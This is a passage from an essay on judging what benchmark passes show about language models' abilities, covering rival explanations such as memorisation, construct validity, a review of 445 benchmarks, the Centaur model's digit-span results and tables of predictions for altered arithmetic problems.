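Independent support for a rival explanation matters because it raises the rival's probability before the test. In the earlier calculation, adding a second rival, under which a model usually passes, reduced the probability of the capacity after a pass to 47%. That rival started with a probability of one in three. If it had started at 2%, with the rest split evenly between the capacity and the rival under which a model usually fails, the probability of the capacity after a pass would have been 87%.

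Sceptics about language models can often meet Halina's standard more easily than sceptics about ravens. Gilestro himself notes that models memorise particular benchmark items and rare facts, but he also shows that they can't have stored everything they read. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text probably took up 4,000 to 15,000. Memorisation is therefore a credible alternative explanation when a model solves a famous puzzle, but a poor one when it solves thousands of unfamiliar problems.

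### Explanations that compete with the capacity

An objection can be well supported and still be irrelevant. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments that language models have no mental abilities, based on facts about how the models work or how developers train them. Two of the four researchers work at Google, which sells such models, but their argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

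They set two conditions for such an argument. The proposed explanation must be incompatible with the mental one, and it must be the better of the two. "The model multiplies matrices" fails both conditions, for the same reasons as Vannacci's claim that language models only predict tokens.

An old riddle provides an example of an explanation that does compete. A father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son, saying "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models gave this answer even to a version in which the mother had died instead. A model that recalls the famous answer isn't working it out from the story, and the altered version distinguishes recalling from working out.

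Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a well-known human one. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, without noticing that it should be Noah. Nobody concludes that they can't understand questions. A model's mistake on the altered surgeon riddle is therefore a reason to set aside its success on the original, but a much weaker reason to set aside its success on problems without a famous answer.

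They also warn that some disputes about tests are really about definitions. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system without feelings can't have beliefs, however well it does on any test. A critic who adds such a requirement after a model passes has changed which capacity is in question and should say so, since the test may still be a good test of the original capacity.

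### Conditions for revising a test

These arguments suggest three conditions for discounting a pass. The critic should name a specific explanation of the pass that competes with the capacity, have some evidence for it besides the pass, and use it to predict a result that nobody has yet seen. *Summits and Goalposts* gives an example of such a prediction in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

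| Objection to a pass | Specific rival? | Independent support? | New prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans took his cue from the questioner | Yes | Yes, trainers were known to signal to animals | Yes, and it succeeded |
| Fine-tuned models learned regularities in Winograd problems | Yes | Yes, some items contained word associations | Yes, and it succeeded |
| GPT-3.5 followed a familiar false-belief script | Yes | Yes, such stories are common in text | Yes, and it succeeded |
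| Chimpanzees have whatever rule fits the latest result | No | Little | No |
| A language model only predicts tokens | No | True of its training, but doesn't compete | No |

A critic may meet the three conditions gradually. One who has a specific, well-supported rival explanation but no result yet has a good reason to run another test and a weaker reason to dismiss the last one. Even a critic who meets all three has shown only that the pass is poor evidence for the capacity, which the system may still have.

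Sometimes a machine makes people notice a standard they had always used. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a student who had made close friends online through text alone. When a class discussed whether an AI could be such a friend, the student realised that online friends expect to meet if one of them travels nearby. The student stated this requirement only after AI companions had become a serious possibility, but already held human friends to it, and would have been hurt if one had visited and not called. A new requirement like this is reasonable if we would apply it to people too. This is harder to judge for ARC Prize's successive tests, which add abilities such as exploration partly because current models lack them.

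### Three accounts of construct validity

Researchers can try to design better tests instead of arguing about a test after a system has passed it. Psychologists have three main accounts of what makes a test valid, and Freiesleben compares them as guides for testing language models.

On the causal account, which Denny Borsboom defended in 2004, a test of an ability is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. To validate a theory-of-mind benchmark this way, researchers would have to find what inside the models tracks beliefs and show that it produces the benchmark answers. Prakash and colleagues came close to this for very short stories, but Freiesleben thinks the standard is too strict for broader abilities for now.

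In Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) turn this into four steps. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list what would have to be true for it to follow, collect evidence for and against each item, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For example, a high score on false-belief stories might support the claim that a model will do well on more stories of the same kind, but the claim that it will understand a worried customer would need further evidence.

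The same steps apply to failures. In a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every method did poorly. Some concluded that lives are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this follows only if researchers can rule out other explanations, such as too little data or data that lacked important facts.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. On this account, an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities, so researchers should map these relations before they write any test questions. In human psychology, for example, people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. If a model scored very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, either the benchmarks would be faulty or the word "reasoning" would mean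 something different for models. For theory of mind, researchers would predict that scores on false beliefs, lies and faux pas rise and fall together across models and correlate less with scores on unrelated tasks.

This remedy suits the claim that a model has a group of related abilities. But Kearns (2025), in a master's thesis titled *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so what looks like a shared ability behind several scores may just reflect the models' size. Scores on false beliefs and faux pas could rise together for this reason alone. Kearns developed a statistical model that separates size from ability, and it predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method that doesn't. Researchers could also compare models of similar size.

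Researchers who use the nomological account may still be tempted to protect a conclusion they favour. When scores don't match the predicted relations, they can blame the benchmark or revise the predictions, and Freiesleben admits that there is no simple rule for choosing. He would usually suspect the benchmark first. But someone could also blame the benchmark just because they dislike the result, so researchers should publish their predictions before they see the scores.

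### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Developers rarely do all of this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts reading the papers.

They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. About a third compared models with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

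These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people read. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But the gaps are probably too large for either problem to explain.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues altered. They consider it a generally valid test of school arithmetic. Its designers presented it as a way to study reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and calculation. Bean and colleagues would measure how much each problem depends on each skill, and let models answer with an expression such as "44 + 58 + 88" so that a mistake in addition doesn't count as bad reasoning. They would also keep some problems secret and publish an analysis of the errors.

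Similar changes to a theory-of-mind benchmark would separate the ability to follow a long story from the ability to work out what a character believes. The designers would also have to say whether "theory of mind" means giving the same answers as people or reaching them in a particular way.

### Severe testing and the Centaur model

A benchmark can have a clear definition and good statistics and still fail to exclude the most credible rival explanation. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues think this has happened repeatedly in comparisons between neural networks and people, in work that Mayo discusses in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*.

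In one experiment, people and networks learned to sort objects into categories that depended on how their parts were arranged, such as which part was on top. Both did well on new objects, which they could have done by learning either the arrangement or only the parts. When the researchers swapped the parts' positions, people changed their answers but the networks didn't, because they had learned which parts an object had and ignored the arrangement.

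Bowers makes a similar criticism of Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments and described in *Nature*. In a comment on Mayo's post, he says Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than existing psychological models in 159 of 160 experiments. But all these tests used further data from the same experiments. A system that had learned statistical patterns in people's choices could predict such data as well as one that worked like a human mind.

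Bowers and his colleagues therefore gave Centaur a task on which the two should differ. People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, but Centaur could often repeat 256. In a reaction-time task, it could respond accurately in one millisecond, or in any other time the researchers requested.

Bowers reports that *Nature* declined to publish this criticism, partly because the editor felt that Centaur was not a theory and should not have to match people in extreme situations. That reply is reasonable if Centaur is presented only as a tool for predicting choices in familiar experiments, since its memory for digits then hardly matters. But if Centaur is presented as a model of the human mind, the limit on short-term memory is one of the first things it should reproduce.

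The digit test would be a poor reason to say that Centaur lacks memory, because it shows Centaur remembering more than a person can. A result may be strong evidence that a model is unlike humans without being evidence that it lacks a capacity. Similarly, a model that tracked the beliefs of 50 characters without error would be unlike us but no worse at theory of mind.

Bowers also thinks that journal editors prefer studies that report similarities between networks and people. His evidence is mostly rejections his own group received, so it is hard to know how general the problem is. If he is right, this preference protects claims that machines resemble us, which is the opposite effect to Gilestro's trap.

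Developers can make a benchmark more severe by writing rival explanations as programs and running them on it. WinoGrande did something similar, using an algorithm to remove problems that simple classifiers could solve from word associations. The best model at the time then scored 79.1%, while people scored 94.0%. For theory of mind, developers could run programs that follow simple rules, such as always naming the object's original location, and add stories that each program gets wrong.

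### Listing rivals in advance

Under a 2026 proposal, researchers would write down two to five other explanations for every headline claim about AI behaviour. This takes less effort than most of these remedies, and it works best if researchers also write down what each explanation predicts.

Take the arithmetic problem about Oliver's kiwis. Suppose that a model may be solving the problem, recalling the published answer, or combining every number it sees in the usual way. Before testing it, researchers could fill in this table:

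| | Original problem | New numbers | Same numbers plus an irrelevant one | New numbers plus an irrelevant one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Recalls the answer | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Combines every number | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The original problem can't distinguish between the three. A model that relies on recall fails when the numbers change, and a model that combines every number fails when the small kiwis are added. The last column is necessary because a model might recall the answer when it can and combine every number when it can't. Such a model would get the first three versions right and fail only when both changes are made together. A benchmark that tested each change separately would not detect this.

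Researchers could also look beyond a system's results, as Cherep and colleagues propose. In Ackerman's game, they could predict which teammate a model should inform, then change only who was in the room when someone moved the object. They would check whether the model's choice changed with the teammate's belief, as well as whether it won.

A list of rival explanations will omit any that nobody has thought of, and researchers may underrate the right one, as Stumpf did with Hans. They can reduce this problem by asking their opponents to add to the list and agree on the predictions. A sceptic who does so has answered Gilestro's question about what would change their mind, and a defender who accepts the same predictions will find it harder to call the test unfair if the model fails.
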